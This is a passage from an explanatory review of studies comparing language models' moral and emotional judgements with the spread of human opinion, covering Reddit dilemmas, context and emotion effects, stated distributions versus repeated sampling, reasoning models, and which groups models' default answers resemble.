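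Each model judged each dilemma as many times as people had, answering "acceptable" or "unacceptable" with a short reason. The table shows the mean absolute gap between the share of people who called the conduct acceptable and the share of the model's answers that did. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025. The council is a mixture of answers from all ten models.

| Model | Gap at temperature 1 | Gap at temperature 0 |
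|---|---|---|
| Council of models | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| o3-mini (OpenAI) | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o-mini (OpenAI) | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3 70B (Meta) | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Qwen 1.5 72B (Alibaba) | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Mistral Large (Mistral) | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (Anthropic) | 0.33 | 0.38 |
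| DBRX Instruct (Databricks) | 0.34 | 0.38 |

In their main text, Russo and colleagues summarise these results as 0.25 for the GPT models and 0.28 for the Claude models, which differs slightly from the individual figures. Adding a Reddit user's age and gender to the prompt did not improve on the GPT models' score, but giving models profiles of human values reduced the gap much further.

### What a gap of 0.25 means

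Two imaginary models help to put these numbers in proportion. One always gives the majority's verdict, and the other always splits its answers evenly.

| People who give the majority verdict | Gap if the model always gives that verdict | Gap if the model always splits evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 65% | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 85% | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.45 |

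If a share *c* of people give the majority verdict, the first gap is 1 − *c* and the second is *c* − 0.5, so the two add up to 0.5. The dataset has almost equal numbers of dilemmas at each level of agreement, so both imaginary models would average about 0.25. The GPT models did no better on average, so a program that reported "50% acceptable" for every dilemma, without reading any of them, would get about the same score.

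The real models' gaps were small when at least 90% of people agreed, and grew as agreement fell. In the most divided dilemmas, the gap was about 0.34 for the GPT models and 0.30 for the council. The real models therefore behaved more like the model that always gives the majority verdict than the one that splits evenly, though less extremely. In a 55/45 dilemma, a gap of 0.34 means the model gives one of the two verdicts about 80% to 90% of the time. Russo and colleagues also report in their 2025 preprint that the favoured verdict was usually "acceptable".

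Chance explains some of the gap, but not most of it. With about 32 human verdicts and 32 model answers per dilemma, even a model that perfectly matched the spread of human judgements would show a gap of about 0.1 when people are evenly divided.

At a temperature of 0, where a model gives nearly the same answer every time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers were too uniform and also often favoured the less popular side. A model that always gives a single verdict has a minimum gap of 0.25, which it reaches only if it sides with the majority on every dilemma. Each time it sides with the minority instead, its gap on that dilemma rises by 2*c* − 1, which is 0.1 in a 55/45 dilemma and 0.9 in a 95/5 one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gap of 0.41 is 0.16 above the minimum, so it must have sided with the minority on at least 16% of the dilemmas, and on about a third of them if these errors were equally common at every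 level of agreement.

Similar patterns appear in other kinds of dilemma. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes work from 2024 on the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare. In that work, larger models mostly preferred the same options as people, but their preferences were almost fixed where people's were graded. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that, when allocating scarce resources, models appear to agree with people in clear cases but diverge sharply from them in contested ones.

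### Limits of the Reddit dilemmas

The people in this study chose to join an English-language forum for judging strangers, so their verdicts probably reflect Western, especially Anglo-American, norms. They could also read earlier replies before writing their own, which may have made them agree more than independent judges would.

The rewriting is a bigger problem, because people judged the original posts while the models judged summaries. To check that the summaries kept the main facts, Russo and colleagues showed 100 people either originals or summaries and asked questions such as who the narrator was and what the dispute was about. Between 86% and 92% of those who read the summaries gave the most common answer among those who read the originals. But nobody collected new verdicts on the summaries, so they may leave out details that swayed the Reddit users.

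Some summaries also leave unclear whose conduct is being judged. In one published example, a 20-year-old files a disciplinary report against her 16-year-old sister, a cashier she supervises, and their family takes the cashier's side. The Reddit users had judged whoever wrote the post, but the summary doesn't identify that person. The prompt asked the models to judge "the main actor", so a model that picked the wrong sister would appear to disagree with people when it had only misidentified whom to judge.

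Rewriting the posts as summaries removed a bias. On the original posts, the models' answers were close to people's when more than 90% of people supported the narrator, but much further away when more than 90% condemned the narrator. On the summaries, the models did about equally well in both cases. But people who ask a chatbot for moral advice usually tell the story in the first person, so the models would probably do worse in practice than they did on the summaries.

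The remaining dilemmas are also unusual, since the filter removed 93% of the summaries. GPT-4o-mini wrote and filtered the summaries and was also one of the models tested, which could have favoured it and perhaps closely related models.

Using only two verdicts probably had little effect on the results. Forum users can also say that everyone was at fault, that nobody was, or that they need more information, but these responses made up only 1.4% of the total. However, the 2026 version of the paper reports that 63% of comments condemned the narrator and 27% supported them, while the preprint reverses these percentages. This makes it hard to tell whether a lean towards "acceptable" follows the forum's general tendency or goes against it.

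### The reasons models and people give

Russo and colleagues also compared the values behind the verdicts. They used a language model trained to detect values on every reason that humans and models gave, which produced 3,783 different expressions, many as specific as "emotional well-being of your brother". A clustering program grouped expressions with similar meanings into 73 heavily overlapping clusters. GPT-4o-mini named and tidied the clusters, and five people then merged, split and corrected them. Four of the five arrived at the same list of 60 values.

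People and models shared nine of their ten most common values, including autonomy, care, respect and honesty. But the models' top ten made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people's top ten. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

The researchers also measured the entropy of the values within each dilemma, on a scale from 0 to 1. It averaged 0.57 for people and 0.46 for models, and the difference was larger in divided dilemmas. If 1 stands for an even spread over all 60 values, these scores correspond to an even spread over about ten values for people and seven for models. This gap is much smaller than the one in the top-ten shares, which suggests that models use fewer values per dilemma and also reuse the same ones across dilemmas.

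Some of this narrowness is expected, because 32 people will write differently from one another and the prompt asked models for a concise reason, which leaves little room for secondary considerations. The value detector may also pick up autonomy more easily in a model's tidy sentence than in a Reddit comment.

A later study, *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026), avoids some of these problems by using a fixed list of reasons and newer models. Three human annotators and several models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, judged each of 500 short moral cases. These three models matched the human majority's verdict 88% to 89% of the time.

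The models agreed less with people about why an act was wrong. For everyday wrongs, annotators and models could tick any of ten moral principles, such as avoiding harm, telling the truth or keeping promises. The overlap between two sets of ticks is the number of principles in both sets divided by the number in at least one. It averaged 0.69 between the three models, 0.42 between human annotators and 0.35 between people and models, with the last figure also covering the weaker open models. People and models all chose avoiding harm most often. After that, the three models chose respect more often than people did, and keeping promises and telling the truth less often.

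In one case, someone who is asked whether they should pay cash at a toll booth says no, because they stole the car. All three annotators rejected this excuse, and two of them called it irrelevant to the toll. Every model also rejected it, but as morally wrong, apparently in reaction to the theft. The annotators came from a pool of five people from central Europe, so their reasons are not a standard for people in general. But the high overlap between models from three companies suggests that combining different models adds less variety of reasoning than combining different people.

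*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) argues that models can identify more moral considerations than they include in their answers. Philosophers had listed the points that a good analysis of each dilemma should cover. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68% to 72% against these lists when they analysed 100 of the dilemmas freely. When asked to write such lists themselves, the models covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points and often included relevant points that the philosophers had left out.

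On this view, the narrow reasons in the Reddit study may partly reflect what the prompt asked for. A high score may be too easy to get, though, since Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model from 2024, reached 81%. A model can also list a consideration without giving it the weight that some people do, and only the weight affects how often the model reaches each verdict.

### Whether the same changes sway people and models

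A model could also match people on a fixed dilemma but react differently when the details change. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested this with 22 models. They started from dilemmas in which a person can break a moral rule to prevent something worse. In one, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then wrote up to three variations of each dilemma, which the researchers reviewed:

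- Consequences: killing the leader could also prevent further deaths and crimes.
- Emotion: a recording carries the hostages' terrified screams.
- Relationships: the hostages are your own family.

The resulting dataset, Contextual MoralChoice, has 302 dilemmas and 585 variations. Each model answered each version 60 times, across three wordings of the question and both orders of the options. The variations made nearly every model more likely to choose to break the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points.

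For comparison, 132 people judged 20 of the dilemmas, with each person seeing only one version of a dilemma. Like the models, people became more willing to break the rule, but relationships had the largest effect on them (12 points), followed by emotion (11) and consequences (8). For most models, consequences had the largest effect, and relationships had the smallest effect on average. The human ranking is uncertain because the margins of error overlap widely (5 to 19 points for relationships and 4 to 13 for consequences). People were also told to follow their gut feeling, which may have reduced the influence of consequences.

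Models and people differ more clearly on individual dilemmas. When a soldier had orders to stand down while civilians were at risk, the variations changed people's answers a lot but barely changed the models'. Sauter and Schirmer suggest that training models to follow instructions leads them to give explicit orders too much weight. In a dilemma about whether to ban a controversial user from a social media platform, spelling out the consequences changed people's answers moderately but completely reversed some models' answers.

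Agreement on the original dilemmas also did not guarantee similar reactions to the changes. OpenHermes 2.5, a small open model, gave the same broad answer as people (break the rule, follow it or undecided) on only 35% of the dilemmas. Yet for the changes to consequences and emotion, its answers tended to shift most on the same dilemmas as people's, with rank correlations of 0.52 and 0.61. GPT-5.1's correlations were all about 0.1 or lower. With only 20 dilemmas, a correlation below roughly 0.45 could easily be due to chance, so for most of the models the experiment is too small to show whether their reactions resemble people's.

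The same survey gives some evidence that newer models match human shares less closely than older ones, which the Reddit study could not test. On the original versions of the 20 dilemmas, the mean gap was 0.27 for GPT-4o-mini (2024), 0.37 for GPT-4.1 (2025) and 0.41 for GPT-5.1 (2025). The gap also grew for Anthropic's models, from 0.26 for Claude 3 Haiku (2024) to 0.31 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025). The newer models were more decisive and followed the rules more strictly, but people were split on 12 of the 20 dilemmas, with between 30% and 70% choosing to break the rule.

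Llama 2 7B, one of the oldest and weakest models, had a gap of only 0.25, but it often refused to answer. If it gave no valid answer to a question in a given format, the researchers recorded a probability of 0.5. Like the imaginary model that always splits evenly, it could therefore score well on divided questions without reflecting how people disagreed. The survey is small, and 86% of the respondents had a European background, but its results show no sign that the gap was closing by late 2025.

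### Adding an emotion to the story

In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (April 2026), Saim and Jiang made a smaller change. They had GPT-5.1 add an emotion to each of 4,678 short descriptions of contested conduct from the same Reddit forum, without changing the action. For example, "buying a purebred puppy" instead of adopting one from a shelter became "Feeling joy, I am buying a purebred puppy" in one version and "Feeling remorse" in another. Seven models rated how acceptable each version was, from 1 to 7, and four people did the same for 100 of the situations. The table shows how far the average rating moved from the original.

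| Rater | Positive emotion | Negative emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.92 | −0.52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.47 | −0.45 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 |
| Qwen3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Person 1 | +0.31 | −0.26 |
| Person 2 | +0.47 | +0.31 |
| Person 3 | −0.05 | +0.08 |
| Person 4 | +0.08 | +0.85 |

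Four of the seven models rated conduct as more acceptable with a pleasant emotion and less acceptable with an unpleasant one, but only one of the four people did. Saim and Jiang suggest that people may read fear or sadness as a sign of difficult circumstances, which can excuse the action. People also differed about particular emotions. Depending on the person, anger lowered the average rating by as much as 1.1 points or raised it by as much as 0.6. Remorse is unpleasant, but it raised all four people's ratings and those of most models, so most models had apparently learned at least this exception.

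Four people are too few to show that people in general don't follow the emotion, and the difference between four of seven models and one of four people is not large. The size of the effect in the smallest models is more convincing, because no person's average moved as far in either direction as Qwen3-8B's. However, the prompt may have enlarged the effect by asking models to consider how much the added emotion changed the action's acceptability.

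The small models' judgements also changed in cases with clearer answers. Saim and Jiang repeated the test with sets of claims about what someone deserves, each with two reasonable and two unreasonable versions. In 20% of the sets, adding a negative emotion reversed which kind of claim Llama 3.1 8B rated higher on average, compared with 3% for GPT-5.1. Zhu and Lazar cite *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), in which unrelated emotional material shifted models' judgements by more than 30% even in fairly clear cases.

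GPT-5.1's answers changed little in both experiments. Its average rating changed by less than a quarter of a point when an emotion was added. Its willingness to break a rule rose by 4 to 5 percentage points in Sauter and Schirmer's variations, compared with 8 to 12 for people, who were tested on a smaller set. This stability is useful when the added words have no bearing on the case, but it also means that GPT-5.1 responds less than people do to details that many of them consider morally relevant, such as whether the hostages are their own family.

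## Does asking for the distribution, or letting the model reason, help?

Models usually match the spread of human opinion better when researchers ask them what share of people would give each verdict than when researchers ask for a verdict many times. A model that could correctly estimate that 60% of people would call an act wrong may still answer "wrong" every time researchers ask for a verdict, because each answer is a new attempt at the best single verdict. Identical answers show that the model is consistent, but not whether it could have estimated the 60%.

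Telling the model to answer like a randomly chosen person doesn't remove the problem. "Wrong" is the best guess about a random person in every run, and the model has no access to its answers from other runs. To reproduce the split, it would have to pick the less likely answer at random in 40% of the runs.

### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, used a biased coin to separate the two abilities. They gave the coin's probability of heads in the prompt and asked for one simulated flip. The probability that the model assigned to "heads" as its next word was often far from the one in the prompt. The results were much better when the model wrote out 30 flips in one answer or stated the probability.

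More recent work suggests that the difficulty is producing randomness. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), frontier models could convert random numbers from one standard distribution into another, which is a fixed calculation, but failed when they had to generate the random numbers themselves. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) describes the same pattern in earlier studies of dice and simulated opinion polls.

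Meister and colleagues then compared the methods on real opinions, using American and international survey questions and people's ratings of how likely they were to read particular books. The prompts named a group, such as Democrats, and half of them also gave the group's real answers to five similar questions. The table shows the total variation distance between each method's distribution and the group's, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their shares for each answer. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. For a yes-or-no question, it equals the gap between the two shares answering yes.

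| Model (2024 or earlier) | Stated shares | 30 answers in a row | Next-word probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

Giving every option an equal share would produce a distance of 0.363. The models' next-word probabilities did worse than this baseline, while their stated shares did clearly better. Writing out 30 answers instead of stating the shares increased the distance by 9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and by 44% for Claude 3 Opus. Part of this increase is unavoidable, because even 30 random draws from the true distribution would be 0.115 away from it on average. This sampling error could account for all of GPT-3.5 Turbo's increase, but probably not all of Claude 3 Opus's.

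Crowd workers who guessed the answers to the American questions and the book ratings had an average distance of 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4's stated shares. Meister and colleagues find GPT-4's smaller distance unimpressive, since people are known to misjudge their political opponents' opinions, and no one would replace a survey with participants' guesses about other people.

### Five ways to ask about moral judgements

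*LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to morality. A representative sample of 727 Americans rated 144 short scenarios from −4 (extremely immoral) to +4 (extremely moral). Half of the scenarios came from earlier research, and half were new versions that changed the harm, the help, the victim's vulnerability or the person's intentions. The new versions were unlikely to be in the models' training data. The researchers also used 38 questions about family and gender roles from the International Social Survey Programme, which surveys at least 1,000 adults in each of 32 countries.

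They compared five ways of getting a distribution from a model:

- Repeated sampling: the model answers the same question 500 times at a temperature of 1.
- Proportions: it states what share of people would choose each point on the scale.
- Mean and spread: it estimates the average rating and the standard deviation, and the researchers draw a bell curve from these two numbers, cut off at the ends of the scale.
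- Fuller description: it also estimates how lopsided and how peaked the ratings are, and whether they form two clusters.
- Blend: the researchers average the proportions with the bell curve.

The table gives the total variation distance from people's answers. The survey rows cover the 36 questions with fixed answer options, pooled across all countries.

| Model and questions | Repeated sampling | Proportions | Mean and spread | Fuller description | Blend |
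|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, US scenarios | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o-mini, US scenarios | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, US scenarios | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-32B, US scenarios | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4.1, family survey | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, family survey | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

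Repeated sampling came last in every row. Its scores are close to what a model would get if it always gave the same rating. If 40% of people chose that rating, the model's distance from them would be 0.60.

The best alternative to repeated sampling depends on the model, and asking directly for proportions is not a safe default for weaker models. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 did well when asked directly for nine or five proportions. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Qwen3-32B did better when they only had to give two numbers, and Qwen3-32B gave usable proportions for just 81 of the 144 scenarios. For these two models, stated proportions were even worse than repeated sampling on an error measure that also counts how far answers are misplaced along the scale (1.61 points compared with 1.43 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 1.92 compared with 1.16 for Qwen3-32B).

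A bell curve also has only one peak, so it can't represent people's answers when they split into two opposed camps. It probably did well here because most of the scenarios didn't divide people that way.

Some of GPT-5's distance of 0.27 comes from sampling noise in the human ratings. The differences between random halves of the raters imply that roughly 90 people rated each scenario, and with so few, even the true distribution would be up to about 0.1 away from the sample. GPT-5 also did better with proportions than with repeated sampling on the new scenarios alone (0.31 versus 0.53), so the result does not depend on familiar material.

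### Averages, countries and the models' own errors

The models' own ratings followed the average American rating closely, with correlations from 0.93 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.97 for GPT-5. Despite its high correlation, GPT-5 was typically off by about one point, with a mean squared error of 1.00 compared with 0.57 for Qwen3-32B. As with EmoBank, correlations with average ratings don't measure disagreement among raters.

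On the family survey, the models estimated each country's average answer to each question. The correlation with the real averages was 0.60 for GPT-4.1 and 0.50 for Llama 3.3 70B. How well they did depended heavily on the country:

| Country | GPT-4.1: error | GPT-4.1: correlation | Llama 3.3 70B: error | Llama 3.3 70B: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.61 |
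| India | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| Sweden | 0.31 | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.75 |
| France | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Japan | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.13 |

Error is the mean squared error in scale points. Japan had the largest error for both models. The order of the other countries differed between the models and did not follow a simple division between Western countries and the rest. The survey data came out in August 2025, after both models' training data ended, but this was the survey's fifth round, so the models may have learned from published results of earlier rounds.

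Pham, Qu and colleagues report in *Distributional Alignment for Large Language Models under Domain Shift* that the distributions models state directly are often miscalibrated, and that predictions get worse when the culture or subject changes.

Dillion and colleagues also asked three of the models to estimate how much people would disagree about each American scenario, and to rate their confidence in their own answers. Their estimates of the standard deviation of people's ratings correlated with the actual values at 0.53 for GPT-5, 0.35 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.32 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The models' confidence was a poor predictor of their errors. GPT-5's confidence had almost no correlation with the size of its error (−0.02), and GPT-4o-mini was slightly more confident where its error was larger (0.20).

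Uncertainty about which label most people would choose is different from uncertainty about how many would choose it, and a model can handle one well without the other. Ni and colleagues give the example of a text that 60% of people label one way. A model that predicts the majority label with 100% confidence is right, so its confidence is justified, but anyone who reads that confidence as a forecast of human agreement will overlook the 40% who label the text differently.

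Some of the disagreement that models predict may be confusion about the text. Dillion and colleagues had people rate how confusing each scenario was. The set included 30 altered scenarios, such as "Person X rescued a tree from an injured kitten," from *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder and colleagues, 2025), which had found that models followed human ratings badly. People found these altered scenarios the most confusing and disagreed most about them. Across all the scenarios, confusion correlated with disagreement at 0.38, and GPT-5 predicted the confusion ratings very well (0.81). A model can therefore score somewhat better at predicting moral disagreement just by detecting that a sentence is odd.

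The models' average error was 1.08 points larger on these altered scenarios than on the originals. After the researchers accounted for confusion and disagreement, the difference fell to 0.44 and was no longer statistically significant. With only 30 pairs of scenarios, the margin of error for that difference runs from −0.21 to 1.08, so confusing wording may explain most of the models' failure or only part of it.

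### Stated shares of emotion and hate speech labels

Ni and colleagues compared the two methods on five sets of binary labels: whether a GoEmotions comment expresses a positive, a negative or an ambiguous emotion (three sets), whether a social media post is hate speech, and which of two chatbot replies is more helpful. They used models with 8 billion to 671 billion weights, all released by early 2025. For each set, they drew 1,000 texts at random and 200 texts on which at least a third of the annotators disagreed with the majority.

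On the divided texts, stated shares had a smaller gap than sampled answers in 98% of 120 comparisons. On the random texts, they had a smaller gap in 93% of comparisons, and in 95% they were better at showing which texts divide people. Sampling was better at predicting the majority label in 72% of comparisons.

This result is partly due to the prompts. In the sampling condition, the model had to predict how "the majority of human annotators will label the post". A model that followed this instruction perfectly would give the same label all ten times, even on a text that split people 60 to 40. The comparison shows that sampling for the majority label hides disagreement, which is a useful warning because many annotation projects do this. It is weaker evidence that models can't imitate a varied population. The coin experiment and the family survey test that more directly because their prompts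 asked for a random participant's answer.

Asking a model directly for the distribution can recover information that sampling its answers misses. For negative emotions, the correlation between Llama 3.3 70B's variance and the annotators' was 0.04 with sampled answers and 0.41 with stated shares. But 0.41 is among the better results. Without demonstrations in the prompt, the average correlation for stated shares was about 0.33 for negative emotions, 0.2 for positive ones and 0.1 for ambiguous ones. So even when asked directly, the models give only a rough idea of which comments people will read differently, and small models fine-tuned on human labels did better on all three emotion sets.

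### Whether reasoning helps

Ni and colleagues also compared reasoning-trained models with ordinary assistants, which they prompted either to answer immediately or to reason step by step first. The table shows the average gap on the divided texts when the models stated the shares and the prompt included no demonstrations.

| Label | Ordinary, direct answer | Ordinary, step by step | Reasoning-trained |
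|---|---|---|---|
| Better chatbot reply | 0.272 | 0.202 | 0.240 |
| Hate speech | 0.233 | 0.207 | 0.222 |
| Positive emotion | 0.294 | 0.237 | 0.260 |
| Negative emotion | 0.279 | 0.217 | 0.261 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.223 | 0.193 | 0.246 |

Step-by-step prompting helped ordinary models in 70% of 50 settings, which combined five model sizes, five label sets, and prompts with or without demonstrations. Reasoning-trained models beat their ordinary counterparts in only 18% of these settings. Forcing them to reason for longer, by replacing the marker that ends their reasoning with "Wait", rarely made a significant difference.

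The figure of 18% makes reasoning-trained models look worse than they were. The full results show that it counts only the settings in which the reasoning-trained model beat both versions of its ordinary counterpart. If all three were equally good, each would come first only a third of the time. The reasoning-trained models beat the version that reasoned briefly, step by step, in 22% of the settings and the version that answered without reasoning in about half, so they were worse than the first and about as good as the second.

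The divided texts also favour estimates near 50%. A program that always answered "50%" would have had a gap of at most 0.17 on them, smaller than every average in the table. It would do badly on the random texts, where people often agree. On those texts, the reasoning-trained models had the smallest gap of the three in 62% of settings. On average, they were also about as good as the ordinary models at identifying which texts divide people. This suggests that reasoning-trained models give more decisive estimates in general, which reduces the gap when people agree but widens it when they don't.

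Ni and colleagues suggest that training on problems with one right answer makes a model worse at representing several defensible ones. To find out why, they read the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning-trained model, and DeepSeek-V3, its ordinary counterpart, on 40 texts where the two gave very different estimates. In 85% of these cases, R1's reasoning kept to the annotation guidelines, on the assumption that everyone would apply them the same way, while V3's covered how people from different backgrounds might react. One post claimed that tech companies were meeting in secret to steal an election, and described the left as desperate to win. R1's reasoning did not treat the left as a protected group under the guidelines, but V3's included the possibility that people on the left would find the post offensive.

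This account is plausible but based on a small sample, and V3's wider estimates did not always reflect people's views. Ni and colleagues found that ordinary models also raised their hate speech estimates when posts used capital letters and exclamation marks. No annotators saw hate speech in a post that read "DEFEND EUROPA", but an ordinary model estimated that 60% would, and its reasoning-trained counterpart estimated 30%.

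The results for individual models raise a further doubt. Only DeepSeek-R1 was trained by reinforcement learning on checkable problems, while the four smaller reasoning models learned by imitating its written reasoning. On the divided texts, R1 beat both versions of V3 in five of its ten settings, though sometimes by tiny margins, and the four smaller models did so in only four of their 40 settings. The weakness was therefore concentrated in the models that had not been through reinforcement learning, but the sample of 40 texts came from R1 and V3, the pair in which it hardly appeared.

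Reasoning has mixed effects in newer models. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) predicted individual people's survey answers from information about them. Turning on reasoning raised the correlation between predicted and real answers by 0.07 for Qwen 3 and 0.04 for Gemma 4, but made no significant difference for Ministral 3. It also made predictions 3 to 21 times slower. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) asked models including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus and Gemini Pro to estimate unknown quantities, and found no overall trend in accuracy as they reasoned more. Neither study used moral or emotional labels, but they give little reason to expect longer reasoning to reliably help or harm.

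Larger models were not consistently better at representing disagreement. Ni and colleagues checked whether each score improved with model size across 30 combinations of label set, prompt and type of reasoning. Majority-label F1 improved in 87% of them, but the gap on divided texts improved in only 57%. For negative emotions, larger models were significantly worse at representing disagreement. Among ordinary models that answered directly, the variance correlation rose from 0.28 at 8 billion weights to 0.44 at 32 billion, then fell to 0.21 at 671 billion. The models came from several developers, so differences in training may explain some of this variation.

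### How much of the failure comes from sampling

In the family survey, having the models state proportions instead of sampling their answers repeatedly reduced the distance from human answers by three quarters for GPT-4.1 and by more than half for Llama 3.3 70B. In the American scenarios, the best direct methods reduced it by 40% to 50%. So roughly half or more of the apparent failure in these tests came from how the researchers asked. The same may be true of the gaps that Russo and colleagues found on Reddit dilemmas, since they also sampled verdicts. But those dilemmas are longer and more specific than survey questions, and the models might estimate the proportions less accurately.

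Whether this result is an artefact of repeated sampling depends on what the test is meant to show. Repeated sampling is a poor test of whether a model has information about human disagreement, but a good test of what happens when thousands of people ask a chatbot for its verdict on the same dilemma. If the chatbot always answers that the act is wrong, those people see only one side, even if it could have reported that 40% of people disagree.

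Developers can partly work around this. Meister and colleagues suggest having the model output the distribution, then drawing answers from it with a random number generator, which suits a simulated survey. For a chatbot, Dillion and colleagues suggest system prompts (the developer's standing instructions) that tell the model to present several plausible moral views or mention that people disagree. Their experiments tested only numerical estimates, not how well a model would explain those views.

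### Why knowing the proportions is not enough

A model can state the correct share for every question and still misrepresent how people's answers to different questions go together. Suppose 60% of people approve of lying to protect a friend, and 60% approve of breaking a promise to help a stranger. Those shares would be the same whether the same 60% approved of both or only 20% did. Williams, Weeber and colleagues therefore argue in *Beyond Marginal Distributions* that researchers should also test whether a model's answers to different questions correlate as real people's do.

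The shares also leave out people's reasons, which determine how they would judge a new case. Imagine that 30% of people would not report a friend who cheated in an exam. Some put loyalty first, and others think the cheating does little harm. If the exam was for a surgeon's licence, many in the second group would probably change their minds, while the first group might not. A model with only the 30% figure can't work out how far that share would fall. To answer faithfully from either group's point of view, it would have to apply what that group cares about to the new facts.

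## Whose judgements do models reflect by default?

When a prompt does not specify whose view to take, language models tend to answer more like people in Western countries than like people elsewhere. In American data, they tend to answer more like White annotators than Black ones. These leanings appear in several studies, but many of the differences are small, and some of the studies do not measure models' defaults.

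Researchers find a model's default by asking it a question they have also asked people, without mentioning any group in the prompt, and measuring how far its answers are from each group's. Suppose that 80% of group A and 40% of group B call an act wrong, and the model always says "wrong". The model is 20 percentage points from A and 60 from B, so it reflects A better, but it never gives the answer of the 20% of A who disagree.

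Comparing averages can hide even more. If half of a group rates an act 1 on a five-point scale and the other half rates it 5, the average is 3. A model that always answers 3 matches the average exactly, even though nobody in the group gave that answer.

A model can also look closer to one group than another only because that group's members agree more with one another. If 95% of group C and 65% of group D call an act wrong, a model that always answers "wrong" is 5 percentage points from C and 35 from D, even though most people in both groups agree with it. Models' answers usually vary less than people's, so this probably affects many comparisons.

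### The tone of political tweets

*Whose Emotions and Moral Sentiments Do Language Models Reflect?* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "affective alignment" for how closely the emotional and moral tone of a model's writing matches that of a group. Tone is separate from position, since two people can both support wearing masks, one out of pride in the community and the other out of grief for the dead.

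The researchers compared 36 models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, with tweets by American liberals and conservatives about covid-19 and about Roe v. Wade, the Supreme Court's 1973 abortion ruling. They inferred each user's politics from the news outlets the user shared. On each narrower topic, such as mask mandates, every model wrote 2,000 tweets. Two small classifiers then scored the human and model tweets for 11 emotions and for moral foundations, and the researchers averaged the scores by topic. Affective alignment is

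S = (1/*n*) Σ (1 − *d*ₜ),

where *n* is the number of topics and *d*ₜ is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's and the group's average tone on topic *t*. This distance is the square root of the divergence, so a divergence of 0.09 gives a distance of 0.3 and an alignment of 0.7. For emotions, the researchers also adjusted the scores so that mistaking joy for love counts less than mistaking joy for anger.

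Nearly all the models differed more from both liberals and conservatives than the two groups differed from each other. Every model was closer to liberals on covid-19, but the models showed no significant lean on abortion. He and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the models learned about covid-19 largely from social media, where liberals are more active, while people have argued about abortion for decades in many other places.

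The models' positive tone may explain part of the lean. When writing about mask mandates, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 expressed much less anger and disgust than people did, and much more optimism. A model that writes positively about everything will be closer to whichever group is less angry about a topic, whatever that group's politics. When the researchers told models to write as conservatives, the tweets became more negative and often moved closer to both groups.

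People who tweet about masks often do so because they feel strongly, whereas the models wrote on request, which may also explain some of the gap. The scores are averages over many tweets, so they don't show whether the models' individual tweets resemble people's. If half of a group's tweets are angry and half are hopeful, a model that mixes anger and hope in every tweet could match the group's average perfectly.

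Questionnaires do not always show the same political leaning. *AI Psychometrics* reports that several older models put more emphasis than politically moderate Americans do on authority, loyalty and purity, which psychologists usually associate with conservatives. This could reflect a real conservative leaning, but a model that agrees with almost every item would get the same result.

### Estimates for 48 countries

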